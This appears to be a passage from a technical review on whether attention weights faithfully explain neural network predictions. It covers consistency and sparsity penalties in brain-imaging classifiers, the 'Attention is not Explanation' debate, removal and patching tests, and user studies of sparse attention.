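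Kan and colleagues trained the network to predict the sex of 503 people aged 8 to 21, then tested which learned connections differed between the sexes. The differences were largest in three brain systems that earlier work on the same data had also singled out. The second term helps explain why the learned matrices differed between the sexes, but not why they differed most in those systems.

### Matching region scores

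A looser design compares one number per region. PR-GNN, the network presented in *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis*, gives each of 84 brain regions a score between 0 and 1 and keeps the top-scoring half. These scores are not attention weights, but the penalty on them is an early example of enforced agreement within a diagnosis. If sᵢ is the vector of scores for subject i, and a training batch contains M subjects from one class, the penalty is

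(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

The paper prints the distance without the square, but then rewrites the sum in a form that is only correct with it. Stack the score vectors as the rows of a matrix S. Each squared distance expands to ‖sᵢ‖² + ‖sⱼ‖² − 2sᵢ·sⱼ, and adding these up over all pairs gives

2M Σᵢ‖sᵢ‖² − 2‖Σᵢsᵢ‖² = 2Tr(SᵀLS)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. L is M times the identity matrix minus a matrix of ones. Mathematicians call it the Laplacian of a network in which every subject is linked to every other. With the factor 1/M², which the paper omits on this side, the penalty is (2/M²)Tr(SᵀLS). That is exactly twice the class variance, so PR-GNN and Kan and colleagues use the same penalty on different quantities.

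Because the penalty squares the distances between patients' attention scores, it acts most strongly on patients whose scores differ most from the others'. Suppose three patients have scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) for two regions. The penalty is 0.51, and 99 per cent of it comes from the two pairs that include the third patient. The pull between two patients grows in proportion to the distance between them, so the first patient pulls eight times as hard on the third as on the second. Without the square, the pull would be equally strong for every pair.

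PR-GNN also computes attention weights between neighbouring regions, but the penalty doesn't constrain them, so they can still vary. The penalty applies only to the first of two scoring steps, because by the second step different subjects may have kept different regions. A high penalty strength (λ₂ in the paper) favours patterns shared by the group over individual ones.

### Matching row sums

Wang and colleagues penalise the attention matrix itself, but only after adding up each row. In their model the row sum is the total attention that a biological pathway gives to all brain regions. The penalty compares the row sums s of M randomly drawn pairs, each made up of a patient and a control:

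L_path = (1/M) Σₘ ‖s_control⁽ᵐ⁾ − s_patient⁽ᵐ⁾‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Like an L1 penalty, this one would have no effect on softmax rows, but the rows in this model need not add up to one.

Two people can satisfy the penalty without having a single attention edge in common:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, pathway A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Patient, pathway B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
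| Control, pathway A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Control, pathway B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The row sums are equal, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is designed to fix the pathways and leave the regions free, in keeping with Wang and colleagues' hypothesis of shared pathways. Summing the columns instead would do the reverse.

However, the penalty is stricter than the hypothesis. Suppose pathway A gives region 1 a weight of 0.8 in a patient and 0.4 in a control. The pathway and region are the same in both people, but this pair incurs a penalty of 0.4, while the pair in the table incurs none. A disorder that strengthens a pathway without changing which regions it affects would therefore count as an inconsistency.

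Wang and colleagues also say that penalizing absolute differences promotes sparsity. The penalty can make the differences sparse, so that most pathways match closely and a few do not, but it does not make the matrices themselves sparse, because two equally dense matrices with the same row sums incur no penalty.

The weight on this penalty is 0.001, a thousand times the weight on the sparsity penalty. If a patient and a control differed by 0.01 in the same direction at each of the 37,170 entries in the autism model, the weighted penalty would be 0.37, more than half the error of a classifier that always gives even odds. A single strong edge that rose from 0 to 0.9 would add only 0.0009. Faint differences spread over many regions can therefore raise this penalty more than the strong edges a reader would notice.

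The model draws ten pairs of patients to compare in each pass through the data, so its 100 passes through the Alzheimer's data give 1,000 comparisons. These cover fewer than 3 per cent of the possible pairs, though each patient takes part in six or seven comparisons on average. The penalty can still affect every patient's attention, because the same learned weights produce all of it.

### Matching the set of edges in use

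Group sparsity requires subjects to use the same edges but lets the weights on those edges differ. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Group Sparse Representation Enhances Brain Network Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*, use it to build brain networks before any classifier sees the data. For each region, they reproduce its signal in subject i, xᵢ, as a weighted sum of the other regions' signals, Xᵢ. The weights wᵢ minimise

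Σᵢ ½‖xᵢ − Xᵢwᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²)

The first term is the error. The second takes each link j, combines its weights across all subjects into a single length, and adds up the lengths.

If two subjects both give link 1 a weight of 0.5, the second sum is √0.5, or about 0.71. If one subject puts that weight on link 1 and the other puts it on link 2, the sum is 1.0. An ordinary L1 penalty would be 1.0 in both cases. Once one subject has a weight of 0.5 on a link, giving the other subject a weight of 0.1 on the same link adds only about 0.01 to the sum, while putting that 0.1 on a link neither subject uses adds 0.1.

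Training therefore tends to keep or remove a link for the whole group. A link that matters to only a few patients may be removed for them too. If it is kept, the other subjects will generally also get a non-zero weight on it, so a non-zero entry in one person's network no longer shows that the person's own data support the link.

Zhang and colleagues apply the penalty within each group. If the groups are patients and controls, a researcher must already know a new person's diagnosis to build their network this way. A penalty in a training loss avoids this problem because the trained model computes attention from the new person's data alone.

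*GSAformer* (2025) classifies brain disorders with a transformer that applies group sparsity across subjects' attention matrices, on the grounds that earlier transformers treat subjects independently and miss what they share. The model starts from the correlations between regions' signals. On plain softmax attention, the sum of lengths above would favor agreement between subjects but have no effect on sparsity. Two subjects with identical rows get a value of 1.41 whether those rows are (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5), while the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) get 1.81.

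*GSAformer* also ties the attention matrices to group-sparse brain networks by constraining the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them. MMD compares two collections without pairing their members. It adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the members are whole matrices, a patient's attention could resemble someone else's brain network as long as the collections match overall. The positions of entries would not matter if the members are single entries. PR-GNN instead uses MMD to push the scores of kept and dropped regions apart within each subject. Resemblance between *GSAformer*'s attention and known brain networks is partly a result of this training constraint, so it is weak evidence that the model learned those networks independently.

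The designs rank the same pairs of subjects quite differently. In each pair below, the first subject has the patient's matrix from the earlier table.

| Second subject | Squared difference between matrices | Difference between row sums | Edges used by either subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same matrix | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Same pathways, other regions | 1.36 | 0 | 4 |
| Same edges at half strength | 0.17 | 0.5 | 2 |

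### Patients with patients, or patients with controls?

PR-GNN and Kan and colleagues enforce agreement within a class, which makes sense if a diagnosis covers one condition. If it covers two, half the patients might have region scores of (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). In a batch with equal numbers of each, PR-GNN's penalty is 1.0, or 0.1 when multiplied by a strength of 0.1. The network can remove this penalty by giving every patient (0.5, 0.5), a pattern that none of them had. The prediction error does little to prevent this, because the labels record only who is a patient, and a network that blurs the two subtypes together may still separate both from the controls.

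Wang and colleagues enforce agreement across classes, which could erase the difference between patients and controls. The labels offer some protection, since the network needs some trace of that difference to make a diagnosis. But the trace can move to something the penalty doesn't cover, such as how attention is placed among regions or the values it passes on. If a disorder made one pathway more influential overall, the trained matrices might instead show equally influential pathways acting on different regions.

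Cross-class agreement can also erase subtypes. If every patient's row sums matched every control's, the patients' row sums would match one another. Subtypes that differ in their pathways would then disappear, but those that differ only in the regions involved could survive.

Some similarities between patients have nothing to do with their disease. In *Contrasformer*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) describe brain-scan collections that combine data from many sites, which used different scanners, scan lengths, inclusion rules and diagnostic criteria. In the autism collection they examined, people scanned at the same site tend to have similar data.

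The effect of a consistency penalty on site patterns depends on how patients and controls were distributed across sites. If every site scanned them in similar proportions, a within-class penalty discourages site patterns because it compares patients from different sites. If most patients came from one site, they already share its pattern, so a within-class penalty would leave that pattern in place while shrinking real differences between them. A cross-class penalty would then discourage the site pattern, but it would also discourage any effect of the disease on the penalized quantity.

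Xu and colleagues try to reduce these effects by letting subjects contribute unequally. Their network uses attention over regions and subjects to build one summary graph per diagnostic group, then contrasts these graphs. They still add losses that encourage consistency within groups, so their method also depends on the diagnosis being a sensible way to group people.

### Comparing a person only with themselves

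A penalty can avoid assumptions about what patients share by comparing two versions of the same person's data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PIME*, do this with brain networks built from fMRI. In each training step, their program picks a quarter of a subject's brain regions at random and deletes every connection to them, which blanks out about 44 per cent of the table. It then compares the network's output for the full graph G with its output for the damaged graph G′:

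λ [KL(P(y|G) ‖ P(y|G′)) + ‖s(G) − s(G′)‖²]

P(y|G) is the predicted probability of each diagnosis. The vector s(G) contains the subject's similarity to each prototype, a typical pattern that the network learns. If there are two possible diagnoses and damage lowers the probability of the predicted one from 0.8 to 0.6, the first term is 0.09. The strength λ is 0.1.

Neither term involves attention, so the network could reach the same diagnosis with different attention patterns. Two patients can also have entirely different patterns, as long as each patient's result stays the same after the damage. The penalty assumes that the evidence for a diagnosis is spread widely enough that losing any quarter of the brain still leaves enough of it. If a disease affected a single small region, a good classifier *should* become less certain when that region's connections disappear, but training would penalize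 it for doing so. This penalty therefore works against a sparsity penalty.

### Making two explanations of one image agree

*ATCON* (Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations of the same prediction. Its "attention maps" are attribution maps, which are computed after a prediction and estimate which parts of the image mattered to it. Grad-CAM gives a coarse map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, and Guided Backpropagation gives a detailed one from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. The two maps can highlight different places, especially when the network was trained on few examples.

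Because the maps differ in resolution, the method compares them indirectly. It turns the Guided Backpropagation map into a soft mask P, multiplies the image x by the mask, and runs the network again. The loss is the negative correlation between the Grad-CAM maps of the original and masked images:

L = −corr(G(x), G(P ⊙ x))

A network could do well on this loss by producing the same map for every image. Mirzazadeh and colleagues note that the classifier must have learned something meaningful before the loss is useful, so they apply it in a separate step after ordinary training. This step needs no labels, although they use labelled images to decide when to stop.

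They tested the method on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects. With four training images per class, fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which balances missed objects against false detections, from 46.9 to 51.6. With 135 images per class, it made no real difference (77.6 before, 77.3 after). The overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the boxes improved less, from 44.6 to 46.4 per cent with two images per class and from 50.0 to 50.2 per cent with four. On videos of hospital patients, F1 rose from 23.1 to 29.7 with 16 clips per class and a network that had already trained on the same clips without labels.

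The method places no requirements on the people or objects in the images, but two explanations can agree on the wrong place. Mirzazadeh and colleagues also tested an older penalty that makes the maps from different layers of one network agree. With four images per class, the penalty raised the classifier's F1 from 46.9 to 48.8, but its maps became worse at locating the objects, with their overlap with the boxes falling from 50.0 to 47.8 per cent.

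## How can a faithful attention matrix be told from one that only looks clear?

Suppose an attention head reads three elements with the values 1, 2 and 3. Three very different rows of weights then give the same output:

| Row of weights | Output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.69 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 1.10 |

The rest of the network receives a 2 in each case, so the prediction error is the same and an entropy penalty selects (0, 1, 0), which is also the easiest row to read. That row describes the head accurately, because a head with these weights takes nothing from elements 1 and 3. But it would be wrong to conclude that the prediction *needs* element 2, since a row that skips element 2 works equally well.

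### Different weights with the same effect

The example is a small case of a general result. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) considered changing a row of weights by a vector δ. The head's output stays the same if Σδⱼvⱼ = 0, where vⱼ is the value of element j. The vectors that meet this condition form a null space. If each value has d entries, the condition amounts to d equations, and keeping the row's total at one adds another. A row of n weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output.

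In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, which leaves one direction, (1, −2, 1). Every row of the form (a, 1 − 2a, a) gives the output 2. BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues examined, has values with 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions.

Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights. Exact zeros can block the step because a weight of zero cannot decrease. For example, (1, 0, 0) is the only valid row that outputs 1. When a row puts all its weight on one element, another row can match its output only if that element's value is a weighted average of the others' values, as 2 is of 1 and 3. Exact sparsity can therefore remove some of the ambiguity that small positive weights leave in place.

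*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that an alternative attention row should count only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it, which leaves fewer alternatives. But this argument assumes the values are fixed, and training can change those too.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect on the output and reading only the rest, which they call effective attention. In the example, all three rows have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These weights no longer add up to one, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version that keeps the total at one, which turns all three rows into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first correction gives the third element the most weight, while the second correction weights all three equally. Both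 turn the sparse row into a dense one.

Even so, effective attention can reveal weights that have no influence on the output. BERT's middle layers put a lot of attention on a token that only separates sentences. This peak looks like a strong link in the raw matrix, but it disappears from the effective attention.

### What an exact zero guarantees

If an attention weight is exactly zero, the head passes nothing along that edge. But the same information may still arrive through another head, or through a third element and a later layer, which is why Lei and colleagues' penalty counts paths as well as edges.

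The guarantee is also weaker when each column's vector already summarises several words. In "not good", the word "not" can still affect the prediction despite a zero weight if the vector for "good" already reflects it. For this reason, Meister and colleagues doubt that sparse attention can identify the words that matter.

The hard gates that Draye and colleagues use leave another small gap, because softmax computes its weights over all the elements before any gate closes. With the third gate closed, the row from the earlier worked example is (0.53, 0.35, 0). Without the third element, the weights would have been 0.60 and 0.40. A closed gate blocks an element's content, but the element's score still makes the other weights smaller. Under sparsemax, an excluded element doesn't affect the other weights unless its score rises enough to bring it back in.

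Weights above zero guarantee even less. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that sometimes used a word it had been instructed not to use. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model's average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Its average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These averages do not show what separated success from failure. The paper calls attention a routing signal and cautions against reading it as a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

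### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes the best-known argument about attention as explanation. It studies ordinary softmax attention in models for text classification, question answering and textual entailment. Most of these models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, followed by one attention layer that combines the resulting vectors. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the attention should change the predictions.

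To test agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews from IMDb, the average τ was about 0.44, so the rankings agreed on roughly 72 per cent of pairs. On posts about baseball and hockey, the average was only 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other.

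Attention weights agreed much better with gradients when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. The average τ rose to about 0.67 for the film reviews and to between 0.75 and 0.79 for the sports posts. Part of this rise comes from how they computed gradients. They held attention fixed, so in the simpler network each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But agreement with leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one word at a time and running the model again, also rose by about 0.375 on average. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from mixing words before attention.

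Jain and Wallace tested whether predictions depend on attention by changing the attention weights of trained models and keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found weights concentrated on "was" that left the prediction unchanged. In many texts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and alternative weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. The main exception was a set of hospital records from patients with diabetes, where a few words probably reveal the diagnosis.

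Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights independently of those parameters. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so there may be no single model that would produce them all. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, and a classifier turns their weights into a single score, so many combinations of weights will give the same score. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, attention can still be one explanation of the output even if others are possible.

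In their own experiments, they first froze attention at equal weights for every word to test whether the task needed attention at all. This barely lowered F1 on two sets of news texts, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both sets from further tests, reasoning that attention does not explain a model's predictions if the model doesn't need it.

Next they gave an LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve its predictions. The table gives F1 scores on two medical tasks and two sets of film reviews, one of which (SST) contains single sentences.

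| Classifier and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

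The adversary in the last row is a complete network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the LSTM's predictions while attending differently. On IMDb, one adversary's attention diverged from the original by 0.405 on average, and its F1 of 0.906 was as good as the original's. The differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately, and the simple classifier mostly performed poorly when guided by the adversary's weights.

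The LSTM's weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task. But the simple classifier is a different model, so its success is little evidence of how the LSTM used those weights. The adversary's low scores also don't show that its attention is unfaithful to the adversary, because the adversary may have moved information about the useful words into the positions it attends to. The experiment is better evidence that attention reflects something real in the data than that it describes the model.

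The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a model. According to Meister and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues went further in 2020 and showed that training can make attention a misleading guide to what a model relies on.

Jain and Wallace suggested hard, sparse attention as a possible remedy, because the selected inputs would be responsible for the output "by construction". This works if attention selects the inputs themselves, but if it selects vectors that already combine information from several words, it only guarantees that those vectors are responsible, not any particular word.

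### Testing a matrix against its model

Gradients take little compute and cover every input at once, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. A classifier that is 99.9 per cent certain may barely respond to a small change in the words that made it certain. Jain and Wallace warn against treating gradients as ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) shows that explanation methods often disagree, so we cannot tell from a low correlation between attention and gradients which of them is wrong.

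A larger change is to remove whole words from the input. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and its attention highlights five words. Without those words, the probability falls to 0.40. This drop of 0.50 is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a large drop suggests that the highlighted words mattered. With *only* those words, the probability is 0.85. The drop of 0.05 from the original 0.90 is the sufficiency score, and a small drop suggests that the highlighted words were nearly enough. Both scores need a baseline, such as the drops from removing or keeping five random words.

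Removal tests can overlook words that have the same effect on the prediction. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either one may change nothing, although the prediction depends on having at least one of them. Deleting words may also confuse a model that never saw texts with missing words in training. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such scores vary with how the inputs are altered and with the class the model predicts.

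Removal tests can also compare different ways of reading the same attention weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance until the decision flipped. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone. That makes sense, because an attention weight does not show how much changing it would change the output.

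When researchers plant the interactions in the data, they know the right answer and can check the attention matrix against it. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) used inputs made of several segments, only one of which determined the label. A model could be accurate and still attend to the wrong segment. Methods that encourage sparse attention made the models more interpretable, which supports sparsity, at least for tasks where a single segment decides the answer.

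When attention misses a planted interaction, though, either the model or the attention map may be at fault. Baer and colleagues point out that even a highly accurate model may not rely on the features its designers intended. If the model learned a shortcut instead, a faithful map would show the shortcut and fail the test.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. In the earlier worked example, the weights were 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, the values were 1, 2 and 10, and the output was 2.4. Suppose all three values are zero for a second input. Patching the third element's zero into the first run lowers the output the most, to 1.2, even though that element has the smallest weight. Patching only the first element lowers the output to 1.9, and patching only the second lowers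 it to 1.7.

Draye and colleagues use patching to compare circuits in sparse and ordinary versions of GPT-2. Patching comes closest to a direct test of faithfulness, because it shows what a component does in the model itself. But the result depends on the pair of inputs. If the third element had the value 10 in both, patching it would change nothing. Other components can also compensate for the patched one, as the remaining words can in a removal test.

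Stability across random seeds does not show whether attention is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained each model eight times with different seeds and found that attention was surprisingly similar across runs on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Attention that varies may still be faithful, since the networks may have found different solutions and each map may accurately describe its own network. Consistent attention may be unfaithful, because a strong enough penalty can push every run towards the same tidy pattern. But when attention varies across seeds, one network's map cannot be treated as a discovery about the data.

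### Comparing a penalised model with an ordinary one

These tests are harder to interpret when a penalty has changed the model. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, calls faithfulness a property of an explanation and a model together, and scores each explanation using the predictions of the model it came from. Comparing an ordinary network with a penalised one therefore changes both the explanation and the model. If the penalised network scores higher, its attention may describe the model better, or the model may have become easier to describe.

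A larger drop in predicted probability when the most attended words are removed may also mean that the model has become fragile. Suppose that removing the five most attended words lowers the probability by 0.40 in an ordinary network and by 0.60 in a sparse one, while removing five random words lowers it by 0.05 in the ordinary network and by 0.30 in the sparse one. Removing the attended words then lowers the probability by 0.35 more than removing random words in the ordinary network, but by only 0.30 more in the sparse one, so the sparse network's larger total drop doesn't show that its attention is more faithful.

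The penalised network also has to be as accurate as the unpenalised one. If it has lost much of its accuracy, it may be easy to explain because it ignores much of the evidence, and its attention matrix is little help to someone who needs the more accurate network. Matching overall accuracy isn't enough, since two networks that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to a fifth of yes-or-no cases.

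Equal accuracy can also mislead when attention matters little to the task. On the news texts in Wiegreffe and Pinter's study, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so a penalty could have changed the weights almost freely with little effect on accuracy. When researchers report that a model's attention became sparse with no loss of accuracy, the model may hardly have needed attention. Freezing the weights at equal values and measuring accuracy is a simple way to check.

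Making attention sparser or more consistent through a penalty is no evidence that it is faithful, so measurements that training did not reward, such as removal or patching scores, are more useful. A researcher could also keep only the largest attention weights of the ordinary network, as many as the penalised one has, and check whether its predictions stay the same. If they do, this simpler procedure gives an equally short list of weights for the model people already use.

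Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims. The claim that attention is sparse is hardly falsifiable when the designers made it sparse.

### A drug–disease model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KGTC-DDA*, rely on sparsity in this way. Their network predicts which existing drugs might treat which diseases, using cross-attention from drugs to diseases and from diseases to drugs. To make the model more interpretable, they show heatmaps of its sparsemax attention. Most weights are exactly zero, and the largest is 19.1 per cent in the drug-to-disease direction and 13.0 per cent in the other. They conclude that the model focuses selectively on biologically plausible associations.

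Sparsemax gives a weight of zero to every element whose score is low enough, whether or not the link is biologically plausible, so the zeros are not evidence that the remaining links are plausible. The attention is also only modestly selective. Each row sums to one, so if no weight exceeds 19.1 per cent, every drug attends to at least six diseases. By the same reasoning, every disease attends to at least eight drugs.

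The heatmaps, whose rows and columns are sorted by average attention, also show strong weights gathered in the upper left corner. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that some drugs focus on specific groups of diseases, but sorting a table of random numbers the same way would also tend to put the large ones in a corner.

The heatmaps and the accuracy figures may not come from the same model. The paper's formula for cross-attention uses softmax, which cannot produce exact zeros, but its section on the heatmaps refers to sparsemax.

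Chen and colleagues tested how much cross-attention matters by training a version of the model without it and comparing the two on three datasets. Removing cross-attention lowered AUROC, the chance that the model scores a known drug–disease pair above an unknown one, from 0.9724 to 0.9719, from 0.9822 to 0.9812 and from 0.9712 to 0.9622. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative when known pairs are rare, fell by about 0.02 on two datasets and 0.08 on the third. So cross-attention helps, but the model keeps most of its performance without it. The full model may still rely on cross-attention more than these numbers suggest, because the reduced version could have learned to compensate during training.

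The paper reports no softmax comparison for the attention maps and no test that removes the most attended diseases or drugs. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a simple test of this kind on a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, deleting the sentences with the most attention and checking how the predictions change. For the drug model, it would also help to count how many strongly attended pairs are known treatments. Only about 1 per cent of all pairs in these datasets are known treatments, so a much higher share among the strongly attended pairs would be notable. The count would have to use treatments held back from training, because the model builds some of its inputs from the known ones.

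### Do people understand models better from sparse attention?

No published experiment appears to have shown people dense and sparse attention matrices from otherwise matched models and measured which they understood better. The closest is *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which studies text classifiers and tests single rows of attention converted into lists of words.

The classifiers were 91.8 per cent accurate on IMDb reviews with softmax attention and 91.5 per cent with sparsemax. For each of 200 reviews, two people saw a word cloud of the five most attended words and guessed the classifier's prediction. They were right 89.25 per cent of the time with softmax and 89.00 per cent with sparsemax, a difference of one guess in 400. When they saw every word with a sparsemax weight above zero, about 13 per review, they were right 87.75 per cent of the time.

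Two other people did the same for textual entailment, seeing one sentence in full and four words from the other. Their success rate fell from 72.00 per cent with softmax to 68.25 per cent with sparsemax. A simple program doing the same task on the same examples improved from 76.5 to 88.0 per cent, so a gain for a program may not carry over to people. When people saw all the words that sparsemax selected, about eight per example, their success rate was 72.25 per cent, about the same as with softmax.

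Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. Two readers per task is also a very small sample. A more serious problem is that someone who sees "excellent" and "great" can guess that a review is positive without knowing anything about the classifier. With softmax, the readers matched the review's true label 88.25 per cent of the time, almost as often as they matched the classifier's prediction. A better test would use reviews that the classifier gets wrong, but given the classifier's accuracy, only about 16 of the 200 would qualify.

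*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) used a harder test, in which each participant saw 40 film reviews with highlighted words and then predicted the model's output on 20 new reviews without highlights. Attention highlights did not help significantly more than random ones (p = 0.14), and neither did highlights from LIME (p = 0.35), a method that explains a prediction with a simple approximate model.

Sparsity in other parts of a network has shown more promise. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) made the final decision layer of an image classifier sparse, so that each class depended on only a few features. In 63 per cent of cases, people who saw those features picked the image that the model scored as more typical of the class. However, attention is usually followed by further computation, whereas the decision layer feeds directly into the output.

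Better faithfulness may not help readers much. Baer and colleagues built artificial time series and a simulated classifier, so they knew which stretch of each curve determined the classifier's decision. They showed 200 people highlights that overlapped with the right stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more curves without feedback. They did worse at 70 per cent overlap than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance.

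When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the classifier had used, some described the wrong one even though their predictions were accurate. Participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Asking readers whether a sparse attention map helped them is therefore a poor test of whether it is faithful.

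## Does sparse attention point to the words that matter?

A sparse row of attention gives the reader a short list of words. In 2021 Meister and colleagues tested whether a text classifier's decisions depend on those words. They had reason to doubt it, because the classifier attends to hidden states, the vectors it computes at each word's position, and these can also carry information about other words.

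They trained classifiers on three of the tasks Jain and Wallace had used: IMDb reviews, SST sentences, and 20 Newsgroups posts about baseball and hockey. For each task they built a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and a transformer with two layers and one attention head, both tiny by today's standards. They compared softmax attention with sparsemax and with sparsegen, whose attention gets sparser as its parameter λ rises towards 1.

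One study measured how much each word mattered using gradients and leave-one-out scores. It scaled each set of scores to add up to one, then used normalised entropy to measure how widely importance was spread. Suppose that deleting the words of a three-word review one at a time changes the prediction by 0.40, 0.05 and 0. The importance scores are then 0.89, 0.11 and 0, and their normalised entropy is 0.32.

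### Hidden states that mix many words

Meister and colleagues also measured how strongly each word affects each hidden state. The normalised entropy of that influence is 0 if a hidden state depends on a single word and 1 if it depends equally on all of them. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.71 is equivalent to about 43 words influencing a hidden state equally. In a 17-word sentence, 0.93 is equivalent to about 14 words.

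The table gives this entropy and two correlations discussed below. Each cell lists the softmax value first, then the sparsemax value.

| Model and task | Entropy of words' influence on a hidden state | Correlation of attention with word importance | Correlation of attention with hidden-state importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
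| BiLSTM, SST | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.48 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

A large weight on the hidden state at "excellent" is therefore weak evidence that the word "excellent" mattered, whichever attention function the network uses. Studies of larger models support this. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits each representation in GPT-2 Medium into the word's own embedding, which is its vector before the network reads any context, and everything the network has added since. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the added part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23 and points partly in the opposite direction, which suggests that context overwrites the word's identity. *LLMs Explain't*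 (2026) reports that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the word embeddings or swapped positions, so a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that its columns still represent the words in their labels.

### A conflict over the sign

If sparse attention picked out a few decisive words, importance should be concentrated on a few words too. Meister and colleagues report that the entropy of word importance was high in every model and setting, and that sparse attention did not lower it. But they also give the correlation between sparsegen's λ and this entropy, using gradients to measure importance:

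| | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

A higher λ means sparser attention, so these negative numbers mean that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser. The paper concludes the opposite, that the entropy of importance "increases as we raise the degree of sparsity". The version in the conference proceedings has the same numbers and sentence. The appendix gives no entropies of word importance, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction. Meister and colleagues plot these entropies for the full range of attention functions, but they cite the plot only to show that the entropies are high.

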